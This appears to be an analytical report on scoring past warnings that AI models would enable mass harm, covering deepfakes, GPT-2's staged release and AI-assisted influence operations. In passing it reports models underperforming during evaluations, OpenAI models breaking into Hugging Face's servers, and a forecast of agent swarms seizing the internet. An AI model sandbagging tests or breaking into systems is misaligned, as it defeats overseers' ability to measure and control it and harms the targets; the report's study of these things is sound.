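# The track record of warnings that existing AI models would enable mass harm

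## What counts as a warning and how to score one

An AI model is software that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, images, sound, computer code or actions on a computer. Since 2019, AI companies, officials and outside researchers have repeatedly warned that particular models would let people do large-scale harm. The best-known warnings concern AI-made fakes in elections, chatbots that might help with biological weapons, cyberattacks carried out with AI, and the text generator GPT-2, which OpenAI at first withheld in 2019. Several other harms drew less alarm.

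The record matters because governments have to decide before the evidence is conclusive. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Rules made too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Past warnings can help a little by showing how often people who raised an alarm on thin evidence turned out to be right, but only if whoever keeps the record decides beforehand what counts as a warning and how to tell whether it came true.

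### Warnings and forecasts

In this report, a warning is a public statement that an existing AI model, released or not, could enable harm to many people. Unreleased models count because someone can already test them. A prediction about systems that nobody has built yet is a forecast and should be scored separately.

News coverage tends to mix forecasts with warnings about existing models. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press story from September, is an example. It reports a forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) could be capable of seizing control of the internet if developers do not spend more time on safeguards. It also recounts OpenAI's disclosure that a combination of its models, including one newly released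 and another still in internal testing, had broken into the servers of the startup Hugging Face. A public statement that the model in testing could let criminals do the same to thousands of companies would be a warning, because the model already existed, even though the public could not yet use it. The story also mentions the mathematician Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that AI would eventually take control from humans, which was a forecast because no finished model existed then.

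Scoring warnings about existing models separately from forecasts about far stronger ones is fair to both sides of the argument. A failed warning does not refute a forecast, and it still counts as failed even if the forecast is plausible.

Most warnings also contain two claims that need separate evidence. A capability claim is about what a model can do in a test, such as write a convincing phishing email, which tricks people into handing over passwords or money. A harm claim is about what people will suffer because others can use the model, such as more of them losing their savings. Speakers, including researchers, move from the first claim to the second, often within a sentence. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) criticizes many papers on AI and hacking for treating a completed test task as direct evidence of risk.

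### From capability to harm

Several things have to go wrong between a test result and an injured public:

1. The model can do the task.
2. Someone who wants to do harm can get it to do the task. This depends on who has access and on the safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and account bans that should stop a model from helping. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, is the hard case, because its maker can neither withdraw it nor enforce safeguards.
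3. The model beats the tools that person already had. The usual word for the improvement is uplift: how much better people do a task with the model than with a search engine, a textbook or ordinary software.
4. The other obstacles fall. An attacker may still need materials, money, laboratory skill, an audience, or a way to collect the ransom.
5. The defences fail, among them spam filters, software patches, police work and fact-checkers.

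A long chain of conditions can be unlikely to hold even when each step is likely. If each of the five conditions has a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the whole chain holds with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. That figure is for one would-be attacker, and cheap tools attract many. If a hundred people each had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real attackers' chances are not independent, since one good filter can stop them all, so neither calculation is an estimate of real risk. But they do show that a long chain does not prove safety when many people can try.

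Unlike with the other conditions, the harm may still occur if the model provides no uplift, but it would have happened anyway, so the warning gets no credit for it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) bases its method on this point by assessing marginal risk, which is the risk an open-weight model adds beyond closed models or existing technology. An analyst first names the threat and the attacker, then describes the existing risk and defences without the model, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

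Kapoor and colleagues checked seven existing studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot show on its own that the model raised the risk. They attributed the field's bitter disagreements to researchers examining different steps under different assumptions. Applying the method does not always reduce concern. They judged the added risk from altered sexual images of real people to be considerable, with no good defence in sight. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low with the models of early 2024, but that judgment is little guide to the risk from later models.

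### What a test can support

A capability test supports the first condition but doesn't settle the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a completed task is, by itself, little evidence of how reliably the system will succeed elsewhere or whether its deployment permits the feared consequences.

Phishing is a good illustration because the capability was never much in doubt. Language models write fluent emails, and OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Lukošiūtė and Swanda looked for the expected increase in phishing. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center had recorded no notable increase in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, had seen a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away free domain names. If that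 is right, scammers were limited by a shortage of web addresses, which better writing could not fix. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite an older argument by Cormac Herley that scammers write clumsy messages on purpose, since anyone who answers one is likely to be an easy victim. On that view, researchers who measured fluency were measuring the wrong thing. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda also allow that criminals may just be slow to take up new tools, and two years of figures are too few to distinguish slow uptake from a lasting lack of effect.

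Some tests cover more of the chain than others. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes three methods of testing for weapons and hacking risks: automated tests, red-teaming by experts who try to get dangerous help from the model, and human uplift trials. An uplift trial compares how well people do with the model against a control group without it. The result is evidence of whether the model helps more than existing tools, at least for people like the participants with similar resources. A trial with biology students does not establish what a trained virologist could do. Participants also get their access from the researchers and don't have to avoid being caught.

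Risk models based on test scores need assumptions to fill the gaps the scores leave. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts with a baseline of attacks without AI, then adds the uplift from AI systems of various strengths. It measures that strength with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, using either Cybench, with 40 hacking exercises, or BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. It also assumes that attackers have complete access to the system's dangerous capabilities. This is sensible for a worst case, but anyone who quotes the result as a prediction should quote the assumption too.

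A bad score can be more informative than a good one, because causing harm requires every step in a sequence, and failure at any one of them is enough to prevent it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how developers typically use dangerous-capability tests to argue that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the necessary abilities. It pairs the tests with threat modelling, which means working out who would do what with the ability. But a bad score can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models in experiments sometimes underperform during evaluations, and they describe a general "evaluation gap" between results before release and usefulness or risk afterwards. Because of this gap, tests can miss harms as well as exaggerate them. In one study they cite, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make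 errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

### Putting a warning in checkable form

Before looking at what happened, a checker should write down which model the warning was about, what kind of user it had in mind (a teenager or a state intelligence service, for example), what harm it predicted and how large, by when, under what safeguards, and how likely the speaker thought the harm was.

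Real warnings rarely include everything needed to score them. In June 2019 the Washington Post reporter Drew Harwell described a race to build detectors for deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered video, images or audio of real people doing or saying things they never did or said. He wrote, in the copy of the story in Valley News, that researchers feared it was "only a matter of time" before someone used such videos for maximum damage, potentially on the eve of a presidential vote. The technique and target are clear enough, but the size of the damage is missing. The warning also has no deadline, so it can be confirmed but never proven wrong.

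Blanks like these are not necessarily the speaker's fault, since people talk to reporters in ordinary language. A checker can often fill a blank from the same person's fuller statements. The checker should then mark it as an inference and settle on it before checking the outcome, because it is very easy to find a generous or hostile reading afterwards.

A warning that a model would be dangerous without filters is not contradicted when the company adds filters and nothing happens. Nor is a speaker who gives a disaster a 10 per cent chance wrong when it fails to arrive; only a collection of such warnings can show whether about one in ten came true. Some statements cannot be scored as predictions because no outcome could prove them wrong. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not exclude the possibility that the models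 would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. That may be an excellent reason for caution, but a checker has to find the firmer claims that came with it.

The score is then one of six labels:

- Borne out: the harm came at roughly the stated size and within the stated time, and people used the model in question, or one about as capable, to cause it.
- Borne out in part: some of the harm came, but it was smaller or narrower than the warning described.
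- Came later with stronger models: people did not cause the harm with the model in question, but did so later with more capable ones.
- Not borne out: the time ran out, people had a real opportunity to cause the harm, and it did not appear where observers would have seen it.
- Untested: the opportunity never arose, the deadline has not passed, or nobody was in a position to notice.
- Too vague to score: no fair reading gives an outcome that would count as failure.

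"Not borne out" is a weaker verdict than "false alarm". A false alarm is a warning of harm that did not come and would not have come even without precautions. The second condition is hard to establish because a warning that prompts successful precautions looks mistaken afterwards, a problem known as the preparedness paradox.

### A worked example: the 2018 deepfake wager

*Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018), a reprint of a story from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes a bet that some researchers who study AI and its effects on society had made by June 2018. They bet cocktails on whether, by the end of that year, a deepfake about a political candidate would receive more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it.

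The terms are unusually well drafted for a bet over drinks. They include a number and a date, and the qualifying words exclude cases that might otherwise count. In the same year, the comedian Jordan Peele and BuzzFeed released a deepfake of Barack Obama as a public warning about the technique, and it drew millions of views. Under looser terms the "yes" side could have claimed a win, but Obama was not a candidate and the makers were open about the fake.

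The evidence points to a win for "no". Tim Hwang, who directed the Harvard-MIT Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, wrote in Undark's *How Worried Should We Be About Deepfakes* (13 December 2018) that the technology had not appeared in that year's US midterm elections. The bet still had eighteen days to run, and Hwang was not neutral, since he thought the fears were overdone. But six months later, *Top AI researchers race to detect 'deepfake' videos* (Harwell, 2019), which quoted many alarmed experts, also reported that AI-generated videos had yet to drive a political scandal of their own in the US. A fake video of a candidate that deceived 2 million viewers would surely have caused one. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* is weaker evidence than its title suggests, because a video could pass 2 million views without altering any election.

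These accounts cover the United States, but the terms as reported mention only "a political candidate", so a fake in another country could have met them. A fake that nobody ever exposed could have met them too. Neither possibility seems likely enough to change the score.

| Question | The 2018 wager |
|---|---|
| Which model | Deepfake tools of 2018, none named |
| Which user | Anyone |
| What harm, how large | A deepfake about a political candidate passes 2 million views before anyone debunks it |
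| By when | 31 December 2018 |
| Under what safeguards | None stated; Twitter and Reddit were trying to clamp down on deepfakes |
| How likely | No odds stated |
| Outcome | Not borne out |

The bet had a deadline, so a viral fake in a later year would not change the result. Less specific warnings about deepfakes in politics need their own entries. The table also shows that the bet did not measure whether viewers believed the video or changed their votes. Two million people can watch a video without doing either, so even a "yes" would have been only a step towards showing harm.

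In this chain, the capability existed, at least in the laboratory. Hwang himself pointed out in June that people could already simulate Obama's voice or a video of Donald Trump, and wondered why nobody had used this in earnest. Access existed only partly. A free program called FakeApp let amateurs swap faces, but Hwang (2020) noted in *Deepfakes*, a paper for NATO's strategic communications centre, that the best results took up to eight processors at a few thousand dollars each, plus people who knew how to use them.

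Uplift is the most likely explanation. Hwang argues in both pieces that propagandists want the most deception for the least money, and that older methods were cheaper. His example from late 2018 is a clip the White House shared of a CNN reporter, Jim Acosta, sped up so that he seemed to assault an intern. A better example came in 2019, when someone distorted a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, to make her speech sound slurred. That crude edit had more than 3 million views, according to Harwell's story, well above the number in the bet. Hwang also credits better detection and a public that had heard about deepfakes and grown wary. This is plausible, but he doesn't measure either effect. He expected the older methods' cost advantage to shrink as deepfake tools became easier to use.

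### How a collection of warnings goes wrong

One carefully scored warning is little evidence about warnings in general, and collecting more from memory produces a bad sample. People remember spectacular failures because they make good anecdotes, but they tend to forget quiet failures, as well as modest warnings that came true and were lost in the ordinary news about the harm. Few popular lists of failed AI scares would include adversarial examples, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss. These are images altered so subtly that a person sees nothing odd while a computer misreads them. The founding paper dates from 2013 and has more than 18,000 citations, and researchers demonstrated frightening attacks on self-driving cars. As of early 2025, however, Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of no documented case in which criminals had used the mathematical version of the technique to do harm in a working system.

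Headlines can make a warning sound stronger than what the person said. Newspapers ran Harwell's 2019 story under the headline "We are outgunned", quoting Hany Farid, a digital-forensics expert at Berkeley. Farid's next sentence explained that people working on making synthetic video outnumbered those working on detecting it by 100 to 1. He was describing staffing, so a checker who scored the headline would be scoring a prediction of defeat that he did not make in that quotation. Hwang cited a New York Times opinion headline from the same period, "Deepfakes are Coming. We Can No Longer Believe What We See", before arguing in his own paper that the threat was real but narrower than usually portrayed. To avoid scoring the headline instead of the warning, a checker has to find the original words, which is tedious.

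A vague warning can be scored as either a hit or a miss. An admirer can match "maximum damage" to any nasty video that turns up, and a critic can say that none was ever bad enough. "Too vague to score" therefore needs its own label. If a checker forces vague warnings into hits and misses, the totals will mostly reflect the checker's temperament. If the checker drops them without saying so, the record makes the people who issue warnings look more precise than they were.

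The last distortion is the hardest to notice because it concerns harms that are missing from the list of warnings. After the quiet elections, some commentators concluded that deepfakes had not done the harm people expected. A reply on the site of Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society objected that deepfakes had been doing harm all along, in ways that many people never saw, and had taken a serious toll on people's lives, especially women's. Someone who checked only the famous political warnings, however carefully, would have missed this. A sound record needs a second search that starts with the victims and works back to find who, if anyone, had warned them.

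## Checking the original words: GPT-2 and machine-written propaganda

GPT-2 is remembered as the model that OpenAI called too dangerous to release and then released anyway, with no ill effects. It is an obvious comparison whenever a company holds a model back, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Whether OpenAI's warning was a false alarm depends on what the company claimed, how confidently, and about what period.

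GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. Given an opening, it could write a continuation that stayed coherent for a page or more, but its output was erratic. About half its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

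### The announcement

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, does not contain the words "too dangerous to release". OpenAI wrote that it was withholding the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and it released a much smaller version for researchers. It could "imagine" people using such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abusive or faked posts on social media, and automate spam and phishing.

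The claims in the post differ a good deal in strength. OpenAI was firm about what GPT-2 could write, and it published samples. It was also fairly firm about the technology as a whole, arguing that these results and earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video implied that fake content and disinformation campaigns were getting cheaper. It was tentative about harm from GPT-2 itself, and gave no probability, number of victims or deadline. The only date was a promise to discuss the release strategy again in six months. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It also admitted that other researchers could reproduce and publish the model, so withholding it would only limit how many did so at first and give the field time to talk.

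OpenAI therefore never made the flat prediction that people remember, but its hedges don't fully exempt it from being judged on its warning. Withholding a model has drawbacks, and by accepting them OpenAI acted as if the risk was real. A fair interpretation is that it expected people who deceive others for money or politics to adopt the full model once it was public, and to noticeably increase the amount of deceptive text reaching readers. The deadline of roughly early 2022 is also an inference. By then OpenAI had dropped the waiting list for GPT-2's much stronger successor, GPT-3, so GPT-2 was no longer worth using for deception.

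### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI published GPT-2 in steps, smallest version first, and watched for misuse between them. It called this staged release.

| 2019 | Parameters | Reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a small model, while the larger ones might produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale |
| May | 355 million | Substantially less risk of misuse than the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
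| August | 774 million | Minimal evidence of misuse, useful applications, and lessons from research partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | Little gain in credibility over the August version, no strong evidence of misuse, help for detection research, and a complete trial of staged release |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so both sets of numbers turn up in accounts of the episode.)

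OpenAI's reasons for the staged release changed over time. In February it wrote mostly about what people might do with the model. By May it was also considering what competitors could build, how easily untrained people could use each size, and how much demand there was for good uses. In August it released the 774-million-parameter version and reported in the same post that survey results had made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". It also said that a worrying finding from a partner or malicious use of that version could still stop the final release. The staged release was therefore a test that could have failed, and few warnings include such a test.

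### What the partners tested

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University asked people to judge whether news stories were credible. In their early work, a person picked out the best of GPT-2's output to imitate a disinformation team. In one group of readers, 72 per cent judged the chosen stories credible, against 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's long report on the episode, also compares GPT-2's versions by size. Readers found hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 per cent of the time, and those from the two larger versions around 75 per cent of the time, which was statistically similar to the Times.

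Kreps and McCain then replaced the person picking the stories with a script that screened out common defects, which is closer to how a spammer would work. Readers rated the stories for clarity, accuracy and believability, and the three ratings made up a credibility score out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible.

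In November OpenAI cited the small last increase in the score, from 6.72 to 6.91, as a reason to go ahead with the release. Kapoor and colleagues later recommended this kind of marginal-risk reasoning, and it is sound when other people have already published something equivalent. It is weaker when the baseline is the company's own previous release, because a series of small steps can add up to a large one. The score rose by 0.84 between the May and November versions, and only 0.19 of that came from the last step. Text can also be credible without changing anyone's mind, and researchers later tested AI persuasion directly.

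Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) on four collections of extremist material: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. They compared the vocabulary and topics of the output with those of the originals and found that the models quickly picked up each ideology and wrote consistent text in it. This supports a claim about what the models could do, but the researchers did not test whether extremist groups were short of propaganda or whether anyone would respond to more of it.

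OpenAI also built a detector that identified the full model's text with about 95 per cent accuracy. That is too low to rely on alone when machine-written text is rare. Suppose 1 in 100 posts on a site is machine-written and the detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. Among 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI had already estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accuracy, and in November it recommended combining its detector with human judgment and with metadata, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

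The Middlebury researchers tried a detector that missed most text from their fine-tuned models but almost never flagged human writing. It was more promising for judging accounts than single posts, because even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from the same account gave good reason for suspicion. Detecting single texts did not get much easier afterwards. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* quotes Naushad UzZaman, co-founder of the company Blackbird.AI, saying in 2024 that reliable solutions did not exist and probably never would. Detection software is therefore unlikely to be the reason any harm failed to appear.

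### The search for misuse

OpenAI's finding of "no strong evidence of misuse" depends on how well it searched. Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential abusers by skill, from curious amateurs through programmers who could build a spam tool to well-funded groups such as state agencies. They monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organizing hate campaigns. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, apparently prompted by the press coverage, but the discussion had declined by mid-May and the participants understood little about the technology. By November OpenAI had seen some discussion of spam and phishing but had found no code, documentation or instances of misuse.

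This is decent evidence about amateurs, who tend to talk on forums, but poor evidence about states. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to tracking them, and they knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2. The search also covered only the months before the full model became public in November. After that, anyone could run the model on their own machine, and OpenAI had no record of what they did with it.

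### The argument about withholding

Withholding GPT-2 did not stop others from building similar models. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Two researchers at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a similar model, in part to show that they could. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, had also planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that keeping the model secret was no longer workable, since motivated people could rebuild it from what OpenAI had already described.

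Another objection came from Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who had built GROVER, a system for writing and detecting fake news. They argued for publishing large text generators because a generator was the best detector of its own output. Solaiman and colleagues replied that publication also enables misuse and that defences are imperfect. They also had some evidence against the technical claim, since a detector they built on RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, beat one of equal capacity built on GPT-2. Private sharing had drawbacks too, since each partnership took long legal negotiation. Solaiman and colleagues also worried that restricted access could further disadvantage researchers without much computing power.

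One argument for withholding a model is that even a temporary delay can be useful. OpenAI hoped that researchers would use the nine months to study countermeasures and that readers would learn to distrust text a little more. Solaiman and colleagues thought the staged release mainly affected low- and middle-skilled abusers, which is plausible because they cannot build their own model. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also released GROVER in steps, and the company Hugging Face kept some of its models private.

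OpenAI also hoped the episode would serve as a test case for developers of more powerful models. That is a reasonable aim, but it would justify practising on almost any model, dangerous or not, so it doesn't support the claim that GPT-2 in particular would be misused. The test had mixed results. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that OpenAI's release method set off a debate and that some people still recommend it, but also gives an example of how it can fail. In 2022, Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and someone leaked the model's files 12 days later.

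### What people did with stronger models

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers, so it could see what people asked for. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than the political disinformation it had prepared for. Its examples are spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Spam was on the 2019 list, so OpenAI had foreseen that kind of misuse but misjudged how common it would be relative to disinformation. OpenAI had also capped the length of GPT-3's output because past propagandists had written long articles by hand. The cap made little difference, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts boosting misleading content could be the greater risk.

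Propagandists did adopt the technology. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied a website with ties to Russia before and after its operators began using GPT-3 (*Generative Propaganda*, PNAS Nexus, 2025). The operators published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people in a survey experiment found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. This is the best support for OpenAI's 2019 claim about cost, since the operators got more output without an apparent loss of quality. The study does not establish that more people read the site.

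Propagandists who used AI still struggled to find readers. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had disrupted five influence operations, which are covert, organized attempts to sway public opinion. They included a Russian network posting political comments on Telegram, a Chinese one praising China and attacking its critics, and an Iranian one writing articles against the US and Israel. OpenAI rated them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity that stays on one platform, to 6. According to The Decoder, none scored above 2. OpenAI found that the Iranian group's accounts on TikTok and two Russian social networks had 10, 76 and 274 followers. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, told reporters that AI helped such groups with volume and translation but not with their main problem, distribution. He also said the groups mixed AI text with human writing (Michigan Public, 2024).

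Later cases were similar over the next two years. Most posts from an Iranian operation that commented on both sides of the 2024 US presidential race got few or no likes and shares, and OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 2. In 2025, typical posts from another Iranian campaign had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments, and OpenAI rated the campaign Category 1. In 2026, a Chinese-linked network tried to stir up opposition to American data centres, and OpenAI found no evidence that its content spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

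These ratings come from a company judging the abuse of its own product, and it can see only part of each operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor that OpenAI had banned the year before. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers might not appear in either company's records. Still, an operation with a large audience is hard to hide from everyone, whichever model wrote the text.

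### The Iranian bylines

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* revealed two operations with a wider reach. In one, operators in Iran invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict to editors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that nearly 100 articles appeared across about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Most were small or medium-sized outlets, but one had almost 2 million Facebook followers. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes a column that a small Florida newspaper ran under the name Ervin B. Hoskins, a freelance writer who did not exist.

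The wording changed in the retelling here too. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes the Iranian output as almost 100 "fabricated news stories". Antoniuk reports that the operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles and prepare pitches. The bylines were certainly invented, but that does not make every article false, and at least one was an opinion column. Counting them as 100 fake news stories would overstate how closely the case matches the first item on OpenAI's 2019 list.

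The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone noticed. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2. These ratings go against OpenAI's 2022 suspicion that short posts were the greater danger. They fit a pattern OpenAI sees in the 30 covert operations it has exposed, where those that get into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. ChatGPT could help the articles make a good first impression on editors, who then gave them an audience by publishing them.

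The other operation shows that a campaign's reach alone is not evidence that AI made it more effective. Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, and OpenAI rated their campaign Category 5, the highest rating it has given so far. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, though they also used it to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, produced much of the centre's published research. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI judged that both campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

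### Two scores

OpenAI's 2019 post contains a tentative warning about one model and a firmer claim about a technology, and they need separate scores.

| Question | GPT-2 itself | Text generators in general |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | The 1.5-billion-parameter version | GPT-2 and similar language models |
| Which user | Spammers, trolls and political operators | The same |
| What harm, how large | More deceptive text reaches readers (inferred); no size stated | Cheaper fake content and disinformation campaigns; no size stated |
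| By when | No date stated; early 2022 inferred | No date stated; scored as of late 2026 |
| Under what safeguards | Full model withheld until November 2019, none afterwards | Monitoring and bans on hosted models, none that a maker can enforce on open-weight ones |
| How likely | "Could", with no odds | Described as already happening |
| Outcome | Came later with stronger models | Borne out in part |

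In the score for GPT-2, OpenAI gets credit for the direction of its worry but not for the timing. The full model was freely available for more than two years before the inferred deadline, and the documented operations used its successors. If nobody had built those better models, the label would be "not borne out". Withholding GPT-2 for nine months cannot explain why so little happened after its full release. A state agency may have used it secretly, but the evidence suggests that the public did not need protection from it.

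The claim about the technology scores better because it did not depend on GPT-2, which often became incoherent. People have since used language models for spam, fake personas, faked social media comments and propaganda articles, and the Russian-linked website measurably increased its output with them. The score is only "in part" because most of the exposed operations reached almost nobody, those that did reach people relied on editors, hired staff and older tricks, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no clear surge in phishing. OpenAI never stated how much harm it expected, so a reader who thinks it meant only that fakes would become cheaper to produce could reasonably score the claim higher.

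## Measuring amount, reach and effect: deepfakes in elections

The 2018 wager depended on whether a single video would pass a set number of views. By 2024 the tools were much better and open to anyone, and nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 or 2024, according to Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. Those years were therefore a good test of whether AI fakes would upset elections.

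Checking whether deepfakes affected elections takes three measurements: how much fake material people made, how many voters saw it, and whether it changed their votes. Amount is by far the easiest to measure, so most of the published evidence is about amount. This is weak evidence of effect, since many fakes may go unwatched and, as with the 2018 wager, views don't show whether votes changed.

A deepfake can also have a real effect that is too small to detect. If a fake reaches a tenth of the voters in a two-candidate race and one in a hundred of them switches sides, 0.1 per cent of all voters have switched. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 0.2 percentage points. No ordinary poll can detect such a shift, but it would reverse an extremely close result. A checker can therefore use public data to rule out a large effect, but can hardly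 ever rule out a small one.

### What people expected of 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation "the most severe short-term risk the world faces" and said AI was amplifying distorted information that "could destabilize societies". Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan quote both phrases in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Simon and Altay collected blunter warnings, including a forecast of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and a remark that anybody who wasn't worried wasn't paying attention.

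Opinion polls are also good evidence that the alarm was widespread. In a survey of eight countries, 84 per cent of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. In a large survey of AI researchers, 86 per cent were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information, and 79 per cent about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. But these polls can't be scored as predictions, because they measured concern, and people can worry about something without expecting it to happen.

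The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect voting systems, wrote before the 2024 election that generative AI would probably introduce no new risks but might amplify existing ones. In September 2024, US intelligence agencies reported that AI was speeding up and improving parts of foreign influence operations, but that they had not seen it revolutionize them.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a warning on 29 May 2024, weeks before a general election. Horton (2024) reports that its researchers urged the media regulator Ofcom and the Electoral Commission to act within a "rapidly diminishing window of opportunity". According to TechInformed, the researchers had found signs of AI interference in only 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, and they described the effect on specific results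 as limited. They worried more about damage to public debate and the harassment of candidates.

A few researchers predicted in writing that little would happen. When Meta released LLaMA, an open-weight language model, in 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that it would not set off a tidal wave of misinformation. They later added that the bottleneck for influence operations was distribution, which AI does not make cheaper. Simon and Altay were also sceptical in 2023, largely because of older research on persuasion. In that research, Kalla and Broockman had combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Nine new experiments of their own also averaged zero. If professionals with large budgets can barely change how people vote in a general election, an amateur with an image generator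 should find it harder still. The argument is good but not conclusive, because a fabricated recording of a candidate confessing to a crime could affect voters differently from ordinary advertising.

These sceptics later judged their own predictions, which is a reason to look closely at the numbers, although most of the numbers come from other people.

### Counting the fakes

Researchers at the Turing Institute followed the British, French and European Parliament elections through June and July 2024. They confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British campaign and 11 in the other two combined, as IET, the engineering institution, reported. Counting only viral items is useful for studying effect, because a fake that few people see can't sway many. The count still has gaps, because someone has to notice an item, recognize it as AI-made and be able to see that it is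 spreading, which is difficult in private messages.

Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 entries in WIRED magazine's list of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They sorted the entries by apparent intent and found no attempt to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to talk to voters, and journalists in Venezuela had AI presenters read the news so that the government could not punish a human presenter. They also counted chatbots' wrong answers to voters' questions as non-deceptive, though these can mislead people just as much. Four of the other 39 entries were financial scams that used politicians' faces, leaving 35 cases of political deception.

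Kapoor and Narayanan's essay first stated that most uses were not deceptive, and a correction changed this to half. Counts this small depend heavily on what the counter chooses to include. WIRED's list even included a video with a hired stage actor that someone had mistaken for AI. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the list may be missing many entries. A separate list by the German Marshall Fund, which began collecting in September 2023, has 133 entries. Even so, both lists are very small for a year of elections in dozens of countries.

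Other counters asked what share of all known misinformation was AI-made. Simon and Altay gathered these figures:

| Where | What the counters examined | AI-made share |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Election-period misinformation that fact-checkers had rated | Under 1% |
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
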